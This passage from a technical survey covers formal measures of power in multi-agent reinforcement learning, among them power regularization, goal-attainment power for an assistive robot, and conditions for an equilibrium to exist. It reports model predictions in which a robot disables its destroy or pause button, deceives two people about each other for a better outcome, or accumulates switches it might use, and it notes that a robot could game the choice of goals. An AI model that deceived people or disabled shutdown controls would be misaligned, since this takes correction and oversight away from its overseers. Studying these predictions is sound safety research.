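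In De Luca's theory, A has actual power over B when B acts for A's sake, and the ability to make promises and threats is potential power. If agent 2 opens the gate for agent 1's sake, agent 1 has actual power over agent 2. One-step adversarial power, by contrast, reflects only that agent 2 could have shut the gate.

In longer games, an agent that wants power can also make another agent's reward depend on it. Suppose there is no gate at first, and agent 2 decides in the first step whether to build one. In the second step, agent 1 names room 4 and gets a reward of 1 unless agent 2 has built a gate and shuts it. Agent 2 has no task reward, and its policy must be optimal in every state, even those it would not normally reach.

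- If agent 2 is rewarded for its power over agent 1, it builds the gate and holds it open. An open gate gives it a power of 1, and without a gate it would have none in the second step.
- If agent 2 is penalised for its power over agent 1, it would shut any gate that existed, since its power would then be 0. But this makes it costly not to build one. In the first step, agent 1 would be expecting a reward of 1, which agent 2 could take away with the single action of building a gate that it would then shut. That gives agent 2 a power of 1. If it builds the gate and shuts it, its power is 0 in both steps.

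The penalised agent therefore locks agent 1 out, although it aims only to have no power over agent 1. If agent 2 instead wanted agent 1's guaranteed value to be high in the second step, it would not build the gate, because without the gate agent 1 would be certain to get in.

### One agent and one action at a time

The measure considers only a single bad action by a single teammate. Suppose agent 2 has to close two bolts on successive steps to keep agent 1 out, and its usual policy is to leave both open. If it closes one bolt, it then returns to this policy and leaves the other open, so its one-step power at the start is 0. Once one bolt is closed, its power is 1. An agent that applies the penalty in every state would start to guard against agent 2 then, but it might have had a better chance earlier. Li and Dennis list longer deviations as future work.

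A similar gap appears with two gatekeepers, either of whom can let agent 1 in. If both open their gates, neither alone can keep agent 1 out, so each has a power of 0. This result is right if failures are independent and rare, since there is no single point of failure, but it is misleading if the gatekeepers are likely to fail together, for example because they run the same faulty software.

### Two ways to train agents

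Li and Dennis trained neural networks with two methods, both intended to produce agents that balance task reward against the power of their teammates.

The first, Sample-Based Power Regularization, adds examples of bad behaviour to the training data.

1. At the start of each practice run, the program picks one agent to learn and another to act as its adversary.
2. At each step, with probability λ, it replaces the second agent's usual action with one chosen to harm the first.
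3. Only the first agent learns from the run.

This is simple, but when λ is very small the agent sees few bad actions and learns slowly from them. It also departs from the definition, because the program decides independently at each step whether the action is harmful. At λ = 0.25, a run of 105 steps would contain about 26 harmful actions, whereas one-step adversarial power is defined for one at a time.

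The second method, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation, calculates the power term at every step, multiplies it by λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. The program compares the actual next step with one in which the teammate takes its worst action, which a second network learns to find. Playing out the rest of the game after every comparison would be too slow, so the program uses the agent's estimate of the value of the resulting state. This estimate has to be accurate even for states that follow a teammate's mistake. Agents normally seldom visit these states, so the researchers start many practice runs from random states.

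In the small games, both methods found the best actions for the values of λ between 0 and 1 that the researchers tried.

### The kitchen experiments

The larger tests used Overcooked, a game in which two agents put ingredients in pots and deliver soup for a shared reward. One agent could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and no recipe combined them. Each agent had a distant private pot, and both shared a closer one. The agents could make nine soups if one used the shared pot and the other its private pot, eight if both used private pots, and seven if they worked as an assembly line. The nine-soup plan was risky because the agent using its private pot could ruin a soup by dropping the wrong ingredient into the shared pot on its way past.

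With λ = 0.25, the results were as follows. The power figures are totals over a run, with standard deviations across five trials.

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 |
| Adversarial samples | 94.2 | 118.4 ± 40.3 | 71.1 ± 13.8 |
| Per-step penalty | 94.4 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 |

With the per-step penalty, the agents lost 10% of their task reward, and the power over each of them fell by about 60%. The drop in task reward is about what would be expected from making eight soups instead of nine. The penalty method did better than adversarial samples for agent 0, but for agent 1 the difference was small compared with the variation between trials. The power totals can exceed the task reward because of the repeated counting described above.

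The researchers measured these powers by trying every possible action of the teammate and playing out the consequences, rather than relying on the networks' estimates. However, the measurements use the same definition of power that the agents learned to optimise, and the experiments do not cover longer or coordinated failures.

In a variant called Explosion, the ingredients were chemicals, and mixing the wrong ones carried a penalty of 100,000. With λ set to 0.0001, each step of exposure to an explosion penalized an agent by about 10, roughly the value of the extra soup.

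| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| Adversarial samples | 105.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| Per-step penalty | 94.2 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 |

The per-step penalty almost eliminated the danger, with the same 10% loss. On average, using adversarial samples did not, which is unsurprising when only one action in ten thousand is harmful. With some training settings, this method did avoid explosions, but the agents then settled on the slower assembly line.

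Li and Dennis attribute much of the large variance to the agents' roles. Either agent could end up using the shared pot, which gave the other agent power over it. The averages therefore combine trials with very high and very low power over the same agent, and may not resemble a typical trial. The roles also give the agents different objectives, although they share every reward. An explosion would hurt both equally, but the power term penalises only the agent whose teammate could cause it.

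The 2023 experiments used small networks in simple grid worlds. The agents always shared a task reward, so the experiments do not show how the penalty would work between agents with conflicting goals.

### Power exercised through messages

*The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) adapts the measure to agents that send each other messages. It calls the original version "standard power" and adds "modified power", which compares the value of agent i's situation after the message it received with its value after the most harmful message. The paper penalises modified power, alone or together with standard power, so that agents learn to rely less on others' messages.

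They developed the new measure because standard power keeps the agent's view of its situation fixed, while a message changes that view. They also wanted to cover messages that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Their test environments were a predator-prey game and a game in which one agent had to open its door at the right time, using messages about another team's doors. They chose environments with several acceptable solutions because a penalty can change behaviour usefully only if the agent has an alternative. The gate game with a reward only in room 4 has no such alternative, since agent 1 can escape agent 2's power only by giving up the reward.

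The formula for modified power assumes that agent i takes the same action after the real message and the harmful one. But a false message normally does harm by changing what the recipient does. The formula can therefore measure how much a message changes the agent's estimate of its prospects without measuring what the agent would lose by believing the message. Suppose agent 2 tells agent 1 which room earns a reward, and agent 1 then names a room. If agent 1 names room 4 whatever it hears, a lie can't change its reward, although it may change the reward it expects.

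Standard power can account for the loss from a lie if the game treats sending a message as an action and what agent 1 has heard as part of the state. Agent 2's worst action is then naming the wrong room. Agent 1 follows its usual policy in the next state, goes to that room and loses its reward. Piazza and colleagues agree that standard power can regulate harmful messages directly when communication is part of the action space.

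## Power as the ability to reach many goals

One-step adversarial power is a loss of task utility, so calculating it requires knowing the agent's task reward. An AI that assists people often doesn't know what they want, and their wishes may change. Heitzig and Potham therefore measure a person's power by how many possible goals the person would reach, and how reliably, if they pursued each in turn. They published a first version in 2025 and a revision in August 2026 that derives more of its formulas from axioms.

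In the 2026 model, an AI called the robot acts alongside one or more people in a finite stochastic game that never returns to an earlier state.

### From one goal to a measure of power

A goal g is a set of states, and a person attains it when the game enters one of them. For example, "be in room 4" is a goal. "Never enter room 4" depends on the whole course of the game, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it also becomes a set of states if each state records how the game got there.

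The person's capability C(s, g) is

- 1 if s is in g;
- 0 if the game ends in s and s is not in g;
- γₕ E[C(s′, g)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state if the person pursues g.

The discount factor γₕ is below 1, so C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. The expectation uses the robot's actual policy and averages over the goals other people might have.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

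Iₕ(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ.

The sum inside the logarithm is an effective number of goals. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. Unlike POWER, the measure does not count second-best results, so a person who wants room 4 and ends up in a room they like almost as much is treated as having missed the goal.

### What the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for Iₕ from conditions that they think a measure of power should satisfy.

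1. Neutrality requires that only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Independence requires that a goal that is equally attainable in two states has no effect on which of them gives more power. If power also rises continuously with each capability, and unreachable goals add nothing, it must have the form F(Σ f(C)) for some increasing functions f and F.
2. Reliability preference requires that power rises when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This makes f strictly convex, so it gets steeper as C rises.
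3. Delay invariance requires that multiplying every capability by the same factor leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Logarithms and negative powers would also satisfy this, but they are undefined when C is 0. That leaves f(C) = C^ζ, up to a constant factor, and convexity requires ζ to be above 1.
4. Additivity requires that if a person plays two games that don't affect each other, and each goal combines one goal from each game, their total power is the sum of their power in the two games. This makes F a logarithm.

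An example with coin tosses shows the effect of ζ. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, one deciding between outcomes W and X and the other between Y and Z. The second person can attain any of the four outcomes, but each with a probability of only 1/2. The effective number of goals is 2 for the first person and 4 × (1/2)^ζ for the second. These are equal at ζ = 1, and the first person has more for any larger ζ. At ζ = 2 the second person has one effective goal and so 0 bits, the same as someone with no choice.

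The formula for C has less support. The axioms for capability allow any rule of the form C(s, g) = F(E[f(C(s′, g))]) with suitable increasing functions, and Heitzig and Potham call their version a pragmatic choice of the simplest form. The axioms also allow f(x) = x³ and F(y) = γₕ ∛y. Without discounting, a probability of 1/2 then gives a capability of about 0.79. With ζ = 2, the four coin-toss outcomes count as about 2.5 goals, more than the two certain ones. The preference for certain outcomes therefore depends on the choice of formula as well as on the axioms.

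Additivity is also exact only without discounting, though the error is small when γₕ is close to 1. The proof multiplies the capabilities from the two separate games. If each goal is one step away, this product is discounted twice, but a person who plays both games at once attains the combined goal after one step, which is discounted only once.

The axioms do not determine ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly because it makes two cases symmetric. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks one of the k outcomes with equal probability whatever the person does, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k at ζ = 2. But this conflicts with their requirement that every state belong to some goal. Under that requirement, the person has always attained at least one goal already, so their power can't be negative and the symmetry does not hold.

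### Goal-attainment power in the gate game

Let the goals be the four rooms, with ζ = 2 and no discounting (γₕ = 1), which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow when the game has a fixed length. Under profile A, agent 1 can reach room 1 with certainty and each of the other rooms with probability 0.85.

| Agent 2's behaviour | Effective number of goals | Agent 1's goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
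| Always opens the gate | 4 | 2 bits |
| Profile A | 1 + 3 × 0.85² ≈ 3.17 | 1.66 bits |
| Profile B | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Always shuts the gate | 1 | 0 bits |

Agent 1 has more power in A than in B, as it did with POWER but not with empowerment. If agent 2 shuts the gate with probability p and otherwise opens it, agent 1's power stays above its value in B until p reaches about 0.18. Raising ζ favours B, where agent 1 has more power than in A once ζ exceeds about 2.5. Counting the start state as a goal already attained would add 1 to every effective number and leave the ranking unchanged.

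Changing the list of goals can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the list contains a goal for each of the 15 sets of one or more rooms, such as "be in room 2 or room 3". Under A, agent 1 is certain to attain the eight goals that include room 1 and attains each of the other seven with probability 0.85, which gives 8 + 7 × 0.85² ≈ 13.1 effective goals. Under B, it is certain to attain every goal except "be in room 4", which gives 14. B now gives agent 1 more power than A, although the game is the same.

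Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the results may be distorted if some goals appear in many more variations than others, or are much broader. They suggest making each single state a goal, so that the model of the world determines the list of goals. The choice of states can then cause the same problem, since a modeller who distinguishes more versions of room 4 creates more goals there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself, and they mention a companion manuscript on how an AI maximising such a measure could game the choice of goals.

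### Modelling what people would do

Calculating C requires a model of what a person would do to pursue each goal. In the 2026 version, this model is an input and can account for the person's mistakes, social norms and false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham specified one such model in detail in 2025.

1. The person has fixed beliefs about what other people will do.
2. The person assumes that the robot will take whichever action is worst for their goal, out of all those it has not ruled out.
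3. The person uses these beliefs to estimate the value Q of each action. With some probability they act out of habit. Otherwise they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βₕQ), so a higher βₕ means fewer mistakes.

The robot then calculates the person's chance of success from this behaviour and from what the robot will actually do. The person's pessimism therefore affects the result only through their choices.

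Heitzig and Potham say they included the worst-case assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not for realism. When the robot rules out one of its actions, this can never make the person's worst case worse, and it may make some of the person's own actions look worthwhile.

In the paper's example, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B and can press one of two buttons. With ζ = 2, the robot's options compare as follows.

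- If it does task A without waiting, the person has one attainable goal and 0 bits.
- If it waits without saying what the buttons do, the person expects both to fail and presses one at random. Each goal has a probability of 1/2, so the person has −1 bit, even if the robot has a secret plan for each button.
- If it commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit.

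A less reliable person who presses the right button with probability c has 2c² effective goals, which is more than 1 only if c is above about 0.71. Below that, a robot that cares only about the person's immediate power will choose a task itself instead of offering the choice.

Heitzig and Potham note that in this example the result would be the same if the person expected an average action from the robot instead of the worst one. The incentive arises because the person reacts to commitments but can't react to secret plans. The 2026 version keeps this feature but replaces the worst-case assumption, supposing only that the person thinks any action the robot has not ruled out is possible. For a single, perfectly rational person, Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot does at least as well by committing immediately to the policy it would have followed anyway.

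The worst-case assumption has a large effect in the gate game. Suppose agent 2 always opens the gate but has not committed to doing so. If agent 1 wants room 2, 3 or 4, it expects a shut gate, so every choice looks equally useless and it names a room at random. Its effective number of goals is 1 + 3 × (1/4)² ≈ 1.19, which gives it 0.25 bits of power. If agent 2 commits to opening the gate, agent 1 has 2 bits, even though agent 2 behaves the same way.

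### Making power the robot's only objective

An objective that covers only one person can harm others, as the bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* illustrates. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's individual power into

P(s) = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ(s)), with ξ above 0.

Each person's contribution to the sum shrinks as their power grows, so the least powerful people have the most influence on P. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have 1 bit of power, meaning each can choose between two outcomes and be certain of getting the one they choose. Taking that choice away from one of them lowers P, however much power the other gains.

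This protection weakens in larger groups. With three people who have 1 bit each, P rises if one person loses their only choice and the other two each go from two options to more than four. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can compensate for such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting everyone this way in a population of eight billion would require a ξ of about 33.

The inequality aversion applies to power, not to resources, so the robot may give everything to one person if twice the money gives someone more than twice the power. In one of the 2025 examples, a person's power in bits is the square of their share of a resource, and Heitzig and Potham find that the robot gives all of it to one person.

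P also falls whenever a person with finite power is added to the model. With ξ = 1, P is 1 for one person with 1 bit of power and 0 for two such people. The model's set of people is fixed, so this doesn't affect its comparisons, but a robot that could influence how many people exist would have a reason to prefer fewer. Heitzig and Potham expect the approach to run into problems with population ethics, and with who counts as human, in very large settings.

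The next step covers the future:

L(s) = −log₂ E[ (Σₜ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ ], starting from s₀ = s.

Here γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, η makes the robot prefer power that is steady over time, and ρ makes it averse to uncertainty. With ρ = 1, maximising L is the same as maximising a discounted sum of rewards, where the reward in each state is −2^(−ηP).

These rewards are always negative, so a shorter course of events can score better merely because it contains fewer of them. Suppose one person always has 1 bit, with ξ = η = ρ = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9. If the game ends immediately, L is 1 bit, and if it lasts one step longer, L is 0.07 bits. A modeller can avoid this by treating final states as lasting forever.

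Finally, the robot chooses actions with probability

πᵣ(a | s) ∝ 2^(βᵣQᵣ(s, a)), where Qᵣ(s, a) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(s′))].

With βᵣ = 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham chose this soft maximisation because the measure will probably miss some important aspects of power, and maximising it fully could push those aspects to undesirable levels. The drawback is that the robot sometimes takes actions it rates as bad.

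In a game without loops, one can calculate all of this by working backwards from the end, but games with loops can have several solutions.

### Menus, confirmations and social norms

This robot limits how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. If each option leads to a different goal, the best number is about (e^βₕ − 1)/(ζ − 1). For βₕ = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, and the person picks the one they want 53% of the time. At the same ζ, the robot would offer a more careful person more options, and that person would still succeed about half the time. For βₕ = 3 and ζ = 3, the robot would offer nine or ten options, and the person would succeed about 70% of the time.

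The robot may also ask for confirmation before it obeys. In the model, it commits to acting after a person has given an order and confirmed it a fixed number of times in a row, and it starts again if the answers differ. Suppose the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and γₕ = 0.99. Their capability for each goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. The 2025 version predicted that the robot would ask twice, because its formula did not discount the first round of questions. The predicted number depends on small modelling choices, but asking at least once is better than obeying at once under both formulas.

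Heitzig and Potham expect, but do not prove in general, that the robot will follow social norms that help people attain their goals. For example, if most people expect others to drive on the right, they will drive on the right themselves, and a robot that drove on the left would cause collisions that reduce people's power.

### Deception, off switches and hidden power

Some of the predicted behaviour is less desirable. Heitzig and Potham describe a game in which the robot can choose what two people believe about each other. Each person has one goal and can cooperate or defect.

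| Actions | Chance of attaining their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
| One defects | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the other |
| Both defect | 1/6 each |

Each of the two people does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. If their beliefs are correct, exactly one of them defects. But if the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the robot's reward is −10 when they have correct beliefs and −3.6 when it deceives them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better outcome might justify the deception. They also suggest that a penalty for the difference between people's beliefs and others' actual behaviour could discourage such deception.

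In another model, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. Leaving a button enabled lets the person reach additional goals, but pressing it deprives them of the robot's help, permanently in the case of the destroy button. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button enabled. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it often or if its own help is very valuable.

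In the 2026 example, the person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γᵣ = 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button enabled if the probability that the person pauses it at each step is below about 1/11. However, the appendix gives these powers in bits and then uses them in a formula that requires effective numbers of goals. If the robot's help is really worth d bits, and ξη = 1, the condition for leaving the pause button enabled instead of disabling both buttons is

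probability of a pause < 1/(γᵣ(2^d − 1)).

For a difference of 10 bits, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. A robot whose help is worth at most 1 bit never has this reason to disable its pause button, but the threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more useful.

In this model, the active robot always helps, and people press the buttons with fixed probabilities. The robot never malfunctions, so nobody needs to stop it, and the main safety benefit of an off switch is missing. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or minimising human power. They intend this to protect people from system failure and excessive dependence, but it could also give the robot a reason to leave an off switch working.

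A robot that cares about people's future power can also protect them by withholding something dangerous. In one 2025 example, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can attain about 100 goals while awake and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if it thinks the person has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of taking it at each step.

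The robot may also gain power while trying to empower people. Heitzig and Potham imagine a series of boxes containing switches, most of which only the robot can read. The robot opens each box, hands over the switches that the person can use and immediately moves on to the next, so it ends up with more switches than the person. If some of the robot's switches could destroy the world, soft maximisation gives it a nonzero probability of using one.

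### The gridworld test

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld with one simulated human and one robot. A locked door separated the human from a goal square, and only the robot could open it. The robot did not know the human's goal, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for each combination of state and action. The parameters were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and βᵣ = 5, and both discount factors were 0.99.

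The researchers trained the robot five times with different random seeds. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the human's way. The last step matters because the robot would still block the human if it stood in the doorway.

The test shows that a learning algorithm can optimise the objective in a small environment and produce helpful behaviour without knowing the human's goal. It provides little evidence for this particular measure of power, because opening the door gives the human access to many more squares. A robot that counted reachable squares would therefore also have a reason to open it, and the researchers report no comparison with another objective. All five runs used the same layout, so they test whether training is reliable but leave untested whether the behaviour carries over to other situations.

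The test had only one human, so it could not involve trade-offs between people. It also had no off switch, no opportunity for deception and no real person whose behaviour might differ from the robot's model. The 2026 version adds no experiments, and Heitzig and Potham leave empirical validation to a companion paper.

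## When the power term has one value and the game has an equilibrium

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot's policy affects how much power people have, and people's power determines the robot's policy. It is not obvious that any pair of policies satisfies both conditions. Fink's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for ordinary task rewards, but with power terms, whether one exists depends mainly on whether an agent's own policy can change its power term.

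### Terms that the agent's own policy does not affect

Some power terms need no new theorem. Guaranteed value depends only on the state, so giving it to an agent at every step is the same as adding a task reward. This is also true of a term based on a hypothetical equilibrium once a rule has selected the equilibrium, because the term then has a fixed value in each state.

POWER and empowerment against the others' actual policies are harder to handle, because the number attached to each state changes when the others change their behaviour. If agent i receives Rᵢ(s, a) + λ · powerᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ) at every step, Fink's proof still works with small changes. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) notes that Fink relied on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem is about a rule that assigns a subset of a closed, bounded, convex set to each point of that set. A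 set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. If the assigned subsets are non-empty and convex and vary suitably from point to point, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

Here the points are policy profiles, and the rule assigns to each profile the subset of all combinations of best responses to it. A profile that belongs to its own subset is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem's conditions hold for the following reasons.

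1. With the others' policies fixed, the power term is a fixed number in each state. Agent i therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal stationary policy, so the set of best responses is not empty.
2. Let V*(s) be the optimal value of state s. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only actions that attain the maximum in V*(s) = max over aᵢ of [ Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ · powerᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) V*(s′) ]. If two policies meet this condition, so does any mixture of them, so the set of best responses is convex.
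3. If rewards, transition probabilities and power all vary continuously with π₋ᵢ, then so does V*. It follows that if a sequence of profiles approaches a limit, and best responses to them approach a limit too, the second limit is a best response to the first. This is the sense in which the sets must vary suitably.

Step 3 rules out jumps in the values, but best responses may still jump. In matching pennies, player 1's best response switches from tails to heads as player 2's probability of heads rises past 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mixture of the two is a best response, so the graph of best responses has no gap.

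POWER varies continuously with the other players' policies if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. Empowerment over a fixed number of steps also varies continuously with them. Goal-attainment power does too if γₕ is below 1 and the agent pursues each goal as well as it can, except where every capability falls to zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but there may be several. The gate game with a shared reward for room 4 has equilibria with values 0 and 1, and adding agent 1's own POWER to its objective removes neither.

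### A jump at zero

Without discounting, power can change abruptly when someone else's policy changes only slightly. Suppose a guard opens a cell door with probability ε at each step, and the prisoner leaves as soon as it opens. The prisoner eventually gets out with probability 1 if ε is above 0, however small, and with probability 0 if ε is 0.

With discounting, the prisoner's capability C for the goal of getting out satisfies C = γ[ε + (1 − ε)C], so

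C(ε) = γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Probability ε of opening the door at each step | Chance of ever getting out | Discounted capability with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

The discounted capability rises steeply but continuously, while POWER at γ = 1 jumps at ε = 0. For example, if the door leads to the hub with four permanent rooms, and all six states have independent uniform rewards, the prisoner's POWER is 1/2 when ε is 0 and 6/7 for every other ε.

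A jump like this can leave an agent without a best response. Suppose the guard values the prisoner's undiscounted chance of getting out with weight λ, but incurs a discounted loss of 1 when the prisoner leaves. The guard's objective is λ − C(ε) for any ε above 0, where C(ε) is the expected discounted loss, and 0 if ε is 0. For any positive λ, the guard can improve on every positive ε by making it smaller, but setting ε to 0 removes the whole power term. There is no smallest positive probability, so the guard has no best policy and the game has no equilibrium.

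If the guard discounts the power term the same way as the loss, the objective becomes (λ − 1)C(ε). The guard opens the door at once if λ is above 1 and keeps it shut if λ is below 1.

### Why it matters whether mixing helps

The guard's power term depends on the guard's own policy. The same is true of any term for the power of someone the agent can help or hinder, including the objective of an AI that maximises human power. An agent with such a term does not face an ordinary decision problem, because its reward for being in a state changes with the policy it is considering.

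Adding two objectives together does not cause the problem. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each agent receives several rewards at once. If each agent gives its rewards fixed weights, the weighted sum is an ordinary reward, so an equilibrium exists. In a game of fixed length, one can construct it by working backwards from the last step.

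Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on how the objective treats mixtures. An objective is concave if a mixture of two options is always worth at least the corresponding average of their values, and convex if it is always worth at most that average. Expected task reward in a one-shot game is both, since a mixture is worth exactly the average. If an objective is strictly convex, mixing options that lead to different results is never optimal, so a game that needs mixing to have an equilibrium may have none.

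Matching pennies with a penalty on effective empowerment is an example. A designer might choose this penalty to discourage agents from seeking influence. If the final state records both coins, a player's effective empowerment is the entropy h(p) of its own choice, where p is its probability of showing heads. With the opponent showing heads with probability q, player 1's objective is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) − λh(p).

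When q is 1/2, showing heads or tails for certain is worth 0, and mixing them equally is worth −λ. Neither player will ever mix, for any positive λ. But if neither mixes, the loser always wants to switch to the other side of the coin, so the game has no equilibrium. If the players received a bonus for effective empowerment instead of a penalty, both showing heads half the time would be an equilibrium.

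*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020) had already proved that games can fail to have an equilibrium in this way. Its players receive several payoffs and combine them with a utility function. If they apply the function to each outcome and then average the results, the game is an ordinary one and has an equilibrium, but if they average the payoffs first and then apply the function, it may have none.

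*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two players each choose A or B and receive two payoffs. Each player's utility is the sum of the squares of its two expected payoffs.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | Player 1 gets (2, 0), player 2 gets (1, 0) | Player 1 gets (1, 0), player 2 gets (0, 2) |
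| Player 1 chooses B | Player 1 gets (0, 1), player 2 gets (2, 0) | Player 1 gets (0, 2), player 2 gets (0, 1) |

Player 1 has a utility of 4 if the choices match and 1 if they differ, and player 2 has the reverse. If player 2 chooses each action half the time, player 1 gets a utility of 1.5² = 2.25 from either action. Mixing them equally gives two expected payoffs of 0.75, for a utility of only 1.125. As in the previous example, neither player will mix and no unmixed profile is stable.

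The utility function that Ropke and colleagues use is closely related to goal-attainment power, although they were not writing about power. If we halve the payoffs, we can treat them as a person's chances of reaching two goals. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squares of these chances is the expression inside the logarithm in Heitzig and Potham's formula, and taking the logarithm doesn't change which policy is best. So if two AIs each choose a policy to maximise the power of a different person, there may be no equilibrium. This is because the preference for reliability makes the sum strictly convex. At ζ = 1, the sum would be linear in each AI's mixing probabilities, and this game would have an equilibrium.

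Ropke and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists if every utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcavity is weaker than concavity and requires only that a mixture of two options is never worth less than the worse one.

Letting agents randomise between whole policies can also restore an equilibrium. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (2023) cites the classical result that every game with continuous payoffs has an equilibrium of this kind. In matching pennies with the empowerment penalty, a player could toss a coin in advance to choose between the policies "always heads" and "always tails". Each policy has an effective empowerment of 0, so the player incurs no penalty. A player who mixed within a single policy would look the same to an observer but incur a penalty of λ. The power term would then depend on how one describes the player's randomness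 as well as on what the player does.

### Objectives that depend on how an agent spends its time

In longer games, concavity in the policy is too much to ask for, since even ordinary task utility is generally not concave in an agent's policy. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Markov Games*, instead require concavity in the agent's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends on each state and action:

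μᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and agent i takes aᵢ at step t).

Normalised task utility is the sum of expected rewards weighted by μᵢ, so it is linear in μᵢ. A convex Markov game allows any continuous utility that is concave in μᵢ, such as a bonus for visiting many different states. The word "convex" refers to losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.

A bonus for effective empowerment, measured one action at a time, also fits this framework. With the others' policies fixed, the mutual information between an agent's action and the next state is concave in the action probabilities. Weighting it by the share of time spent in each state gives a function concave in μᵢ. A penalty for effective empowerment is convex, so it falls outside the framework, which is consistent with the matching pennies example.

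Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply directly to convex Markov games, because the average of two optimal policies may not be optimal. Suppose an agent enters a second state with probability p and otherwise goes to room X. From the second state, it enters room L with probability q and otherwise goes to room X. It never leaves either room. With γ = 0.9, the discounted share of its time in room L is 0.81pq. Let its utility be minus the squared difference between this share and 0.2025, so every policy with pq = 1/4 is optimal. One such policy has p = 1 and q = 1/4, and another has p = 1/4 and q = 1. Their average has p = q = 5/8, which gives pq ≈ 0.39, so it is not optimal.

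The optimal set is convex when expressed in occupancy measures. In policies it is a curve, which can be shrunk continuously to a single point. Gemp and colleagues prove that best-response sets in convex Markov games always have this property, called contractibility. They then prove that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists, using a 1952 theorem of Debreu that requires only contractible sets. Finding such an equilibrium is computationally hard even in ordinary stochastic games. They propose an approximate method that is not guaranteed to converge.

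Barakat and colleagues extend the result to utilities that depend on every agent's occupancy measure, provided that each utility is differentiable and jointly concave in these measures. For example, an agent's utility can reward coverage by the whole team. Joint concavity excludes some simple objectives, such as the product of two agents' occupancy measures.

Their proof follows the direction in which each agent could improve its policy fastest.

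1. They assume that play visits every state with positive probability. This holds if the starting state could be any state.
2. They show that if an agent can't improve its utility by any small change to its policy, then it can't improve it by a large one either. Without concavity, an agent could be stuck at a local maximum.
3. They define a rule that moves every agent's policy a little in its best direction, then returns it to the nearest valid policy if the probabilities have gone out of range. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when this rule leaves it unchanged.
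4. The rule is a continuous function from the set of policy profiles to itself. Brouwer's theorem says that any such function on a closed, bounded, convex set leaves some point unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

This argument needs only Brouwer's theorem because the rule assigns a single profile to each profile, where the best-response rule may assign many.

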